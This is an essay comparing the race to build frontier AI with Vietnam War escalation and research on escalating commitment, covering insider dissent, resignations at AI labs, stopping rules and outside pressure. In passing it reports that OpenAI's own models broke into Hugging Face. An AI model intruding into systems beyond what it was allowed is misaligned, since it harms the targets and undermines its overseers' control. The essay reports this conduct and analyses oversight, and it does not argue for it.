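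He points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he doesn't think this calculation settles the matter when probabilities are so small. He won't name the highest risk he would accept, but he thinks the current risk is far above it, in the double digits. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. The risks aren't fully independent, since a safe release is some evidence that similar models are safe, but it is weaker evidence about much stronger models.

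The taxi comparison leaves out the other drivers. If several taxis are carrying the same passengers towards the same gap, one driver's refusal doesn't save them. Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely motives of AI leaders. But he compares acting on it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and says that explaining behaviour doesn't excuse it. This is a fair reply to a driver who makes no effort to get the others to stop, but it is less convincing against one who has offered to stop if they do.

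His point about consent holds even if the bet is a good one, because estimating all the odds correctly doesn't give leaders the right to decide for everyone else. He accepts that giving every person a veto would block almost any large project, and asks instead for democratic consent from an informed public.

### What looks like escalation, and what doesn't

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all helped to found the companies or labs they run. In Staw's original experiment and in the civil wars Prorok studied, the people who made the first decision were the ones who kept going, so one would look for self-justification in these founders.

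They may also dread falling behind while they are in charge. Like the presidents in Ellsberg's stalemate machine, a chief executive may accept that the company could lose its lead one day, but not before the next model or funding round.

Each step has also increased the pressure to take another. Companies need new models to pay for the computing power they have already ordered. Stronger models have also created dangers, such as automated hacking, that the companies now cite as a reason to build even stronger ones. Similarly, in Vietnam, Hanoi's response to each American escalation became a reason for the next.

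AI scaling is achieving its intended results, so the theory of escalation, which concerns failing projects, applies only if safety is the part that is failing. In that case, the theory predicts that companies will respond to bad news about safety by committing even more to scaling, and outsiders can check whether they do.

The pace also differs. The presidents in Ellsberg's account did as little as they could, while AI companies have behaved more like the generals who wanted to do more.

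Companies with no sunk costs also race, as xAI did in 2023. AI leaders would also share in a catastrophe, unlike the leader in the simplest model of gambling for resurrection. They could still escalate, because trying to justify past decisions can lead people into real danger. But a leader who sees the risk clearly needs a further reason to go on, such as a belief that rivals would cause the catastrophe anyway.

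### Four tests

New entrants give the clearest evidence so far. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. This fits both a race and a bet that a better developer should win. It fits escalation poorly because the new companies had no history, although Amodei and Musk did have a personal history, since both had helped to build OpenAI.

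A change of leader would be a good test of whether AI scaling is escalation, but there has hardly been one. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Nobody can say how much the scaling depends on the founders until an outsider has run one of the frontier AI companies for a year or two.

OpenAI's response to a hack by its own models is a partial test of how companies react to bad safety news. On 18 August 2026, after the models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that, for the models it was about to release, the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding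 good results, for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI was also reacting to tests suggesting that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyberattack abilities.

It released GPT-6 Astra 16 days later. Five days after that, according to Axios, it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

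If OpenAI had simply been escalating, or had thought any delay would be fatal, it would not have put its largest run on hold. The pause best fits a reasoned bet, if the new safeguards were good enough to justify the release. It could also fit a race in which OpenAI believed it could spare a few weeks. Reuters asked when the slowdown had begun and got no answer, so outsiders can't work out how much time OpenAI gave up.

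OpenAI's pause might also have shown how companies respond when a rival slows down, which would be the best way to tell a trust dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic paused some training around the same time, but reportedly to investigate its own models, so its pause is weak evidence of whether it was following OpenAI. A good test needs a slowdown that rivals can see and believe, and a partial pause with no published start date was not easy to see or check.

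The evidence so far favours a race over escalation as the main reason the companies exist and compete. It is much weaker for distinguishing a race from a reasoned bet, because someone who believes rivals will carry on has a reason to bet.

| Event | If it is escalation | If it is a race | If it is a reasoned bet | Observed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entrants | People with no history in AI stay out | They join if they might win | They join if they think they can do it better | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI joined, citing distrust of earlier labs |
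| Replaced leaders | An outsider slows down | Little changes | Policy changes only if the newcomer judges the odds differently | No lasting replacement at these companies |
| A rival's slowdown | Little changes | Others slow too in a trust dilemma, and press on in a prisoner's dilemma | Others slow if rivals were their main reason to hurry | OpenAI slowed in part; no clear response from rivals |
| Bad safety news | The company presses on or spends more | It slows only as far as its lead allows | It slows until the problem is fixed | OpenAI paused some training, then released a stronger model |

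## Why do people with doubts stay and go along?

Leaders need advisers to draft their options and staff to carry them out, and some of those people also have doubts. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department from 1961 and later on the National Security Council staff, then left in 1966 to teach history at Harvard. He wrote about why doubters like him had gone along with the war in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), an essay in The Atlantic.

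### The effectiveness trap

An official who objects too often loses influence. Thomson wrote that the most ominous complaint about a bureaucrat was that he was "beginning to lose his effectiveness". So an official lets one bad decision pass in order to be heard on the next, where the same reasoning applies. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It also discourages resignation, because anyone who leaves gives up any chance, however small, of preventing something worse. By his account, it caught rich and famous officials as well as junior ones.

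It can be sensible for officials with doubts to save their influence for the most important decision, but waiting helps only if they eventually object. In the middle of an escalation, they can't easily tell which decision is the most important, since a bigger one may always be ahead.

Officials also had more ordinary reasons to keep quiet. Senate committees had publicly attacked diplomats who had reported frankly from China in the 1940s, and Thomson thought the memory made their successors reluctant to report the Viet Cong's strengths. In early 1965 an older colleague advised him to "steer clear of the whole Vietnam mess". If the people who know most about a problem avoid it, people with fewer doubts end up doing the work.

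Hope made it easier to stay. In January 1965 one of the administration's highest officials told Thomson not to worry about plans to bomb the North, because a neutralist government would come to power in Saigon first and politely ask the Americans to leave. After the bombing began, Thomson and others told themselves that a peace conference would surely take place within six months.

The effectiveness trap is a rather flattering explanation of silence, because it assumes that the silent official means to speak up later. Ellsberg explains his own silence less kindly. He concluded on his first visit in 1961 that South Vietnam was a "sure loser", yet he went on to work on the war at the Pentagon. His boss there, John McNaughton, once told researchers who had studied the Viet Cong's morale that if they were right, "we're fighting on the wrong side". Neither man pursued the thought, and Ellsberg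 writes that this was because acting on it could have damaged their careers.

In 1966 Ellsberg belonged to a study group at the American embassy in Saigon. Nearly everyone in it believed that most American bombing and shelling, apart from close support for troops in combat, did more harm than good and should stop. They expected the military to dismiss that advice, so they asked only for a study of the effects. Nobody ever carried out the study.

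### The licensed dissenter

George Ball voiced his doubts about Vietnam in memoranda and meetings, and his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. At each new stage of escalation, they asked him to make his case. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right. The others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing, and the escalation went ahead. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. Thomson himself had enjoyed it when his White House boss called him his "favorite dove".

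A written opposing option can serve the same purpose. In the summer of 1964, Johnson asked for a wide range of choices to consider after the election. According to Thomson, Johnson's advisers gave him bombing and two alternatives that nobody could take seriously, which amounted to blowing up the world or running away.

Doubters who had stayed partly to restrain the policy also spent much of their time helping the administration defend it. They were good at talking to critics of the war because they shared many of the critics' worries, so officials sent them to meet clergymen, academics and peace campaigners. One senior White House doubter spent three quarters of his working days on this. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and argued unsuccessfully for a question mark after the title.

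Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner, so none of this proves that Ball should have done either. He resigned in the autumn of 1966, well into the build-up he had opposed.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave these choices their standard names in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. But voice is strongest when the organisation believes they might leave. Hirschman thought licensed dissenters lost power because the organisation didn't expect them to leave, and because colleagues find predictable objections easy to discount.

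An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, whereas a driver who switches car brands no longer has to drive the bad car. Hirschman pointed out that when people can't fully escape a policy by leaving, they have more reason to stay and prevent the worst as the policy deteriorates. He thought this was usually an excuse for opportunism. But he accepted that when a government could do catastrophic harm, it might be vital to have some sensible people inside during a crisis, even if they had gone along with much they objected to in order to remain there.

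Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay to explain why no leading official had resigned in protest and then campaigned against the Vietnam War. He thought too few American officials were willing to leave. But none of Johnson's senior advisers resigned in public protest, so the Vietnam record can't show whether doing so would have worked.

### McNamara's silence

Robert McNamara voiced his doubts before he left. On 1 November 1967 he gave Johnson a memorandum that proposed halting the bombing of the North, holding the number of American troops steady and handing more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese. Johnson didn't accept the advice. Later that month, the public learned that McNamara would leave to run the World Bank. He later wrote that he did not know whether he had quit or been fired.

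Robert McNamara left the Pentagon at the end of February 1968 and ran the World Bank until 1981. He said almost nothing in public about whether the Vietnam War had been a mistake until his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, where he wrote that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong". More than half of the Americans who died in the war did so after he left office.

In his memoir, McNamara said he hadn't resigned earlier because he was loyal to Johnson and to the presidency, and because he believed until his last day that he could still influence Johnson's decisions. The second reason closely matches the effectiveness trap. Neither reason explains very well why he stayed silent for 27 years after leaving. He no longer had any influence over the war to protect, and Johnson left office in January 1969. In his new post as head of an international bank, he depended on governments, which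 probably gave him another reason for discretion.

McNamara left without publicly criticizing the war, and Johnson's meetings lost a critic. His departure may still have helped, because his successor, Clark Clifford, was soon arguing for limits on the war despite his reputation as a hawk. Doubters who stay because they expect someone worse to replace them may be mistaken.

No one can say how much a public break by McNamara would have changed. When Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to the press in 1971, he hoped other insiders would follow his example, but he saw little sign that they did. He blamed this largely on his prosecution, which began with charges carrying up to ten years in prison. McNamara could have criticised the war without leaking secrets, so he would have risked much less.

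### Resignations at AI companies

AI researchers have been much more willing to resign publicly. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control superintelligence, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and that same month Leike joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI to build frontier AI.

The clearest change that month came from a narrower complaint. Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their agreements. OpenAI could address this complaint by deleting a written term, a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down research.

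Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In a letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for its vagueness, and that vagueness made it hard for Anthropic or a regulator to act on.

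Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what is at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

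Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have started to vest two months later, though he kept his shares in OpenAI (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as a way to raise Anthropic's value. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what the pressure would make it do later. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon offered no documents, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. But if the danger lies in the race itself, there may be no single act of wrongdoing to reveal.

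Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead who publicly backed Coxon, kept his job. He said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" (Axios), which suggests he thinks work there can still help, though it isn't an argument for staying. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that employees were more worried the more senior they were.

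Hubinger and Marks stayed but voiced their doubts, so they don't fit the simple version of the effectiveness trap. They are closer to Ball, though with a much larger audience. A company that lets its staff voice such doubts may be unusually honest, but it may also come to treat that candour as proof that it has taken the problem seriously.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that there will be little political will to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. His move combines exit with voice, since he no longer works at Anthropic but can still use what he learned there. But an outside evaluator still depends on access that the companies grant or the law requires.

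David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned with an essay in The Atlantic in early October, after three and a half years at the company. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one human mistake could not cause a disaster.

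Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) reports that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 as a sceptic about catastrophic risk and came to think that he could not rule it out. His account is useful because he did not join looking to confirm a fear he already held. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

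### What did the resignations change?

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that people more senior than Coxon had been saying much the same thing since 2023. He thinks the timing made the difference, because Americans had since turned against data centres. A belief can also spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true, so the number of views is weak evidence of the strength of Coxon's argument.

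By early October Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Sam Altman had backed him. Coxon deserves little credit for this. The Hugging Face break-in, "Pacing the Frontier" and Jakub Pachocki's essay all came before Coxon resigned. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon's post (Axios), too soon for the post to be a likely cause.

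There is also some evidence that people with doubts can do good by staying. In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. People inside the company had to design those tests, run them and report the failure. This is more evidence for staying than Ball had in 1965, though it doesn't show that the staff could have stopped a launch that executives were determined to make.

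### Should they leave?

In October Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter asking people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had played down the risks himself for years so he could continue work he loved.

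Bengio has an interest in the answer, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and told his readers that it lacked "people like you". This doesn't make him wrong, and his offer answers one practical objection to leaving, since researchers could carry on with safety work elsewhere.

The best argument for staying is that some safety research needs access to the strongest models, which outsiders often can't examine until their release, if then. This argument applies well to Hubinger and much less to Coxon, whose job was to help make models more capable. For people in Coxon's position, the usual argument is that somebody else would do the work anyway. Benton says many safety researchers similarly fear that less conscientious people would replace them.

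Suppose a safety researcher finds ten serious flaws a year and a replacement would find seven (the numbers are invented). If the researcher leaves, three more flaws a year will be missed, rather than ten. If the replacement would find nine, the difference is only one, and a public warning needs to do very little good to outweigh it. So anyone who claims to be easily replaceable can't also claim that staying does much good. The argument for staying depends on the replacement being worse, and McNamara's replacement was not worse.

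Leaving would have more effect if many people left together. A company can replace one researcher within months, but if it lost most of a specialised team, it would have to delay its models or release them with weaker checks. Bengio is addressing everyone at once, but each reader has to decide alone. If only the most worried people respond, the companies will keep building with a less worried staff.

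Money and law affect these choices too. An employee whose shares vest in stages always has a reason to wait a few more months, much as an official in the effectiveness trap has a reason to wait for the next decision. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over an alleged leak, which could make others cautious whatever the facts of the case. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or their managers, but not those who go straight to the public, as Coxon did.

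The companies could provide better evidence by showing an outside auditor every formal objection from safety staff, what the objector asked for and what happened next. If objections regularly delayed or changed launches, staying would look worthwhile. If executives heard every objection and still launched on schedule, the staff would be in Ball's position. When someone leaves, the auditor could check whether the company changed the practice that person had criticised, and whether a rival that had lost nobody made the same change.

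A person can run a smaller test, without waiting for anyone's records, by writing down now what would be bad enough to resign over and giving a copy to a friend. If one of those things happens and the person finds a reason to stay, the friend will have good grounds to suspect the effectiveness trap.

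## What has stopped escalation inside organisations?

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a project must pause or end. An employee can set a private one by writing down what would make them resign. Organisations can set stopping rules for whole projects, and psychologists have compared these rules with other ways of getting people to stop.

Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) describes an experiment modelled closely on Staw's original case. All the participants had made the first investment themselves and received bad news about it, but different groups received different instructions. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarises the instructions and the results.

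| Instruction | Further investment after bad news |
|---|---|
| List the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No clear reduction |
| Set minimum results below which you will change course | Lower |
| Reassurance that eased the need to justify oneself | Lower |
| "Your decisions are a reliable sign of your ability" | No clear reduction |
| "We will judge how well you made the decision" | Lower |
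| "We will judge how your first investment turned out" | Higher |

Asking people to think harder did little, perhaps because anyone can find advantages in an option they have already chosen. The last result is awkward for companies and electorates, which mostly judge leaders by outcomes.

The results on accountability may not be real, however. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They followed the original as closely as they could and found no effect. They also found none in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability. They didn't test minimum targets or reassurance, so the evidence for those still comes mainly from the original study.

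Boulding and colleagues' *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997) tested senior executives, who showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products. Giving them better information did little to reduce this bias. Neither did asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch, which is in some tension with Simonson and Staw's result for minimum targets. Giving the executives a rule they had not written themselves worked better, and having a new person make the decision worked slightly better still. Neither removed the bias completely.

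A plausible reason for the difference is that people who set their own limit feel entitled to revise it. According to Pala and colleagues, Boulding's team thought better information failed to stop escalation because managers distorted it to justify continuing. Managers who believed they could control the uncertainties also tended to persist.

Pala and colleagues had some success using information to reduce escalation. They gave students a failing supermarket strategy and up to €1 million to invest in it. Even without help, students cut their average investment after bad news, from €774,000 to about €624,000. Those who saw a list of important factors invested €489,000, and those who saw a diagram of how the factors affected each other invested €433,000. The overall difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the diagram was not reliably better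 than the list.

There is less evidence from working organisations. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested Staw and Ross's advice and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who hadn't made the first one, but no support for reducing the risk of failure.

### When a budget stops the wrong project

A budget is the most common stopping rule, but it can make people stop too early. The psychologist Chip Heath argued in 1995 that people often respond to sunk costs this way. They set a mental budget for a project, usually no more than they expect to get back, and count everything they spend against it. They then refuse to go over the limit, even if the next dollar would bring in more than a dollar. Heath found this pattern in experiments.

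Suppose a company budgets $10 million for a product it expects to earn the same amount. It has spent $8 million when it learns that finishing will take another $4 million. That would bring the total to $12 million, so a manager who sticks to the budget cancels the product and loses $8 million. Finishing would cost $4 million and bring in $10 million, for an overall loss of only $2 million.

Heath expected people to escalate mainly when they had set no budget or found it hard to track what they had spent. If he was right, wars should be especially prone to escalation, because they use up lives, money and prestige, which nobody can add up against a limit.

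A company can avoid some of these mistakes by reviewing a project when its budget runs out instead of cancelling it automatically. But this again raises the question of who should do the review. If the project's own managers do it, the budget limit does little more than determine when they ask for more money.

### New managers and old loans

Banks provide a useful test outside the laboratory because they have to put figures on their failures. A bank that expects borrowers to default makes a provision, an allowance for losses that immediately reduces its reported profit. When it gives up on recovering the money, it writes the loan off. A manager who approved the loan has a reason to delay both steps.

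Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted both provisions for bad loans and write-offs. The researchers had expected this because new managers might be more willing to admit losses. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that managers lost their jobs over bad loans.

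That check isn't conclusive, because a board may foresee trouble before it appears in the accounts and hire someone to deal with it. Newcomers also have a reason to exaggerate the losses they inherit, since a bad first year makes later years look better.

*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) examined 79 changes of chief executive at Indian government-owned banks. Chief executives there leave at a fixed retirement age, so the timing of a change doesn't depend on how well the bank is doing. In a new chief executive's first quarter, provisions rose by 8.5% relative to income. The extra provisions predicted loans that later went bad, so they weren't just an accounting trick.

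But the newcomers also cut lending by about 7% during the year of the handover, and the cut didn't come from dropping borrowers whom their predecessors had been keeping afloat. Around the newcomers' first results, the banks' shares did 1.7% worse than market movements would have predicted. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the newcomers were protecting themselves against inherited risks they couldn't yet see. A new leader has little to lose by admitting a predecessor's mistakes, but may also turn down good projects to stay safe.

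A bank can get some of the benefit of replacing its leaders by rotating its loan officers instead. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy was to move borrowers to a different loan officer after about three years. Each month, officers rated their borrowers from 1, the safest, to 5. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, the ratings were of little use. After allowing for other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

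Officers had a good reason to become more honest. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms, but the harm to their careers was two to four times as great if a successor exposed the problem. Successors' careers did not suffer in this way for bad news they reported in their first six months. Ratings also became more accurate for firms that stayed with the same officer, so the prospect of a successor was enough to make officers more honest. This is good evidence that people hide failures to protect their reputations, and that an organisation can make hiding them riskier.

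### Shoreham's way out

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, at an estimated cost of $75 million. According to Ross and Staw's *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993), the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years, and the company then abandoned the plant without ever putting it into service.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made evacuation a central issue. In 1983 Suffolk County's government concluded that people could not leave the area safely in an emergency and refused to take part in an evacuation plan. By then the company had put so much money into Shoreham that abandoning it without compensation might have meant bankruptcy.

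The company replaced its chief executive in 1984, but the new one, William Catacosinos, had already served on its board, and he kept the project going for another five years. An outsider might have done the same, because the finances would have been no different.

A settlement with New York State in 1989 finally allowed the company to abandon the plant. The company agreed to give it up for a token $1, and the state agreed to support electricity price increases that would restore the company's finances. Federal regulators granted the plant a full operating licence a few weeks later, but the company went through with the settlement.

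This case comes close to testing whether a leader will stop when offered a safe exit. The settlement made stopping much less painful, and the company stopped just as the plant's legal prospects were improving. It isn't a clean test, because the state and county would have gone on fighting the plant. The exit also left customers, who had never chosen the project, paying higher prices for a plant that never served them.

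### Denver's cheaper alternative

Once Denver started looking for a way out, it found one much sooner. The city had hired BAE Automated Systems to build a computer-controlled baggage system for its huge new airport. The airport opened in 1995, a year and a half late and at three times its original budget (Zulkey, 2023, *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*).

Ramiro Montealegre and Mark Keil followed the baggage project in *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* (2000) and divided its de-escalation into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the earlier course of action, searching for an alternative, and carrying out an exit strategy.

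Denver was slow to recognise the problem with its new airport's automated baggage system. The city announced and missed several opening dates, and in a test in the spring of 1994 reporters watched the system crush bags and scatter clothes. In May the mayor, Wellington Webb, hired Logplan, a German consultancy that had not designed the system, to review it. Logplan recommended a conventional alternative. In August Webb ordered a backup system of belts, tugs and carts for about $50 million, and the airport opened the following February. United Airlines used a reduced version of the automated system until 2005.

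The trade publication ProjectsAtWork puts the cost of the delay at $1 million a day. At that rate, the backup cost as much as 50 days of delay, so the city could have justified it long before August 1994. The city had needed a comparison with an alternative more than it needed better information about the automated system.

The four phases describe one case, and they don't explain why the city moved from one to the next when it did. Webb had an advantage over Shoreham's managers, who couldn't open a nuclear plant without the reactor. He could give up most of the baggage system and still open the airport, which was the project voters cared about.

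### Stopping a clinical trial

Medical researchers have developed stopping rules further than most, because patients can die if a trial goes on too long. Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee, which usually includes doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist or a patient representative. Members should not work for the sponsor, run the trial or have a large financial interest in the result.

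In a typical drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. The sponsor may know how many patients have died in total, but not how many died in each group. A separate statistician compares the groups for a committee, which meets in private and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The people with the most invested in the drug don't see bad early results, so they can't explain them away.

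Each look at the data is another chance for a fluke, so the committee can't stop the trial the first time a difference looks statistically significant. Before the trial starts, its statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary, which specifies how large the difference must be at each look to justify stopping.

In an invented trial, half of the patients get a drug and the other half get a placebo. The trial is due to end after 400 deaths, and the committee looks at the results after every 100. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to come from either group. A widely used boundary, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, requires very strong evidence to stop early on and only slightly more than usual at the end. In this trial, that means stopping when one group has had at least 42 more deaths than the other.

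| Deaths so far | Split that stops the trial | Split that would pass an ordinary 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71–29 | 61–39 |
| 200 | 121–79 | 115–85 |
| 300 | 171–129 | 168–132 |
| 400 | 221–179 | 221–179 |

If the drug did nothing, a committee that used the ordinary test each time it looked at the data would have about a 10% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Using the boundary instead lowers that chance to just under 5%.

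If the drug is harmful and 60% of deaths occur among the people taking it, the trial has nearly a 50% chance of stopping by the second look at the data and about an 87% chance by the third. Stopping after 200 deaths instead of 400 would prevent about 40 deaths caused by the drug.

Committees can also recommend stopping for futility, when a trial has little chance of succeeding. This is closer to the usual problem of escalation. Suppose the sponsor had hoped that only 40% of deaths would occur in the drug group, but after 300 deaths the groups are level at 150 each. To cross the boundary now, the drug group could have no more than 29 of the last 100 deaths. Even if the drug worked as well as the sponsor had hoped, the chance of that would be less than 2%. The committee can then recommend stopping without deciding whether the trial was a mistake.

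Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug, and on 30 November 2006 its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that the drug would be one of the most important compounds of the generation. Two days later, Pfizer learned that the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients had found 82 deaths among those taking torcetrapib with a standard cholesterol drug, compared with 51 among those taking the standard drug alone. Pfizer ended torcetrapib's development that day.

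A gap of 31 deaths would not have stopped the invented trial, but committees usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The committee could only advise Pfizer, but its advice would have been very hard to ignore, because no company could easily defend giving patients a drug after independent experts had told it that more patients taking the drug were dying.

### How people get round the safeguards

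Boulding's new decision makers, the incoming bank managers and the monitoring committees all had less to lose by stopping than the people who had started. A leader can weaken this safeguard by handing over to a protégé, who may take on the old commitment as bidders did in the auction experiments. Trial sponsors often select and pay their own monitoring committees, so the rules on members' interests matter. Outsiders also depend on insiders for information, and a committee that sees only what the project's managers choose to report will usually agree with them.

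Setting a threshold for intervention in advance makes bad news harder to explain away, but people can still change what they report. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a study of a bank that tried to stop its loan officers from escalating. The bank stepped in when a borrower's risk rating became bad enough, so some officers avoided giving bad ratings. The system still seems to have done more good than harm.

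Managers can also redefine the measure, delay the test or rewrite the threshold as they approach it, which is a danger for AI companies' safety frameworks too. Clinical trials are less vulnerable because deaths are easy to count and hard to reclassify. Few other projects have such a clear measure of failure, and a vague one leaves room for argument. Even a clear rule can be wrong if circumstances change, as Heath's work on budgets shows, so someone other than the project's leader should have the power to override it.

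Leaders are also more willing to stop a project if stopping won't ruin them. Kindler remained Pfizer's chief executive for four more years after the company dropped torcetrapib. But a leader who knows someone else will cover the losses may start more bad projects or hold out for a better deal, as a utility can when its customers need electricity.

An organisation can limit this problem by punishing concealment more than failure. The Argentine bank in effect did this, since reporting a bad loan hurt an officer's career, but leaving the loan for a successor to find did much more damage. This works only if a successor is likely to look. A chief executive who controls the board and has no plans to leave can expect to keep bad news hidden for a long time.

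## What has stopped escalation from outside?

A leader who can keep bad news inside an organisation still depends on outsiders for money and support. Lyndon Johnson was running short of both by March 1968, when he stopped sending large numbers of additional troops to Vietnam.

At the end of January, during the Tet new year holiday, communist forces attacked cities and bases across South Vietnam. They suffered very heavy losses and could not hold the cities. Days before the attacks, General William Westmoreland had sent Washington a year-end report describing an enemy in decline. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c*, the volume of the Defense Department's history that covers these weeks, the Joint Chiefs' assessment 17 days later "differed markedly" from his.

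Johnson first responded to the attacks by escalating, ordering about 10,500 more troops to Vietnam within two weeks. Ginsburgh (1968), a general on the White House staff who compiled a history of the period that autumn, thought the president seemed eager to send reinforcements and step up attacks on the North.

On 28 February General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, brought Johnson a much larger request: 108,000 troops by May, 42,000 by September and 55,000 by the end of the year. Newspapers later put the total at 206,000. Staff estimated that meeting the request and rebuilding the forces left at home would require calling up 262,000 reservists. Johnson had refused to order a large call-up since 1965, and earlier increases had been small enough to avoid one.

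### Clifford's questions

Johnson asked Clark Clifford, who was about to replace Robert McNamara as defense secretary, to lead a review. Clifford told WGBH in *Interview with Clark M. Clifford* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1981) that he still believed in the policy when he arrived, and that he spent three days questioning the Joint Chiefs. He said they didn't know how long the war would take or whether 206,000 men would be enough. Their only plan for winning was to wear the North down, and they saw no sign that it was close to giving up. He said he had turned against the war before his committee reported.

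The report was more cautious than that. On 4 March the committee recommended sending 22,000 troops at once, calling up reserves and deciding later about the rest. It proposed a study of strategy but no new peace initiative. Clifford may have only partly persuaded his colleagues, or he may have remembered changing his mind faster than he did. He had certainly changed it by 22 March. Notes of a meeting that day, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968*, show him arguing for sending only support troops and for a limited halt to the bombing.

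The public learned of the request on 10 March, when The New York Times published the figure of 206,000. Two days later, Eugene McCarthy made a strong showing in the New Hampshire primary. On 18 March, 139 members of the House called for a review of the war. Johnson had decided on 13 March to send another 30,000 men, and planners soon added 13,500 to support the troops who had gone in February.

### The advisers change their minds

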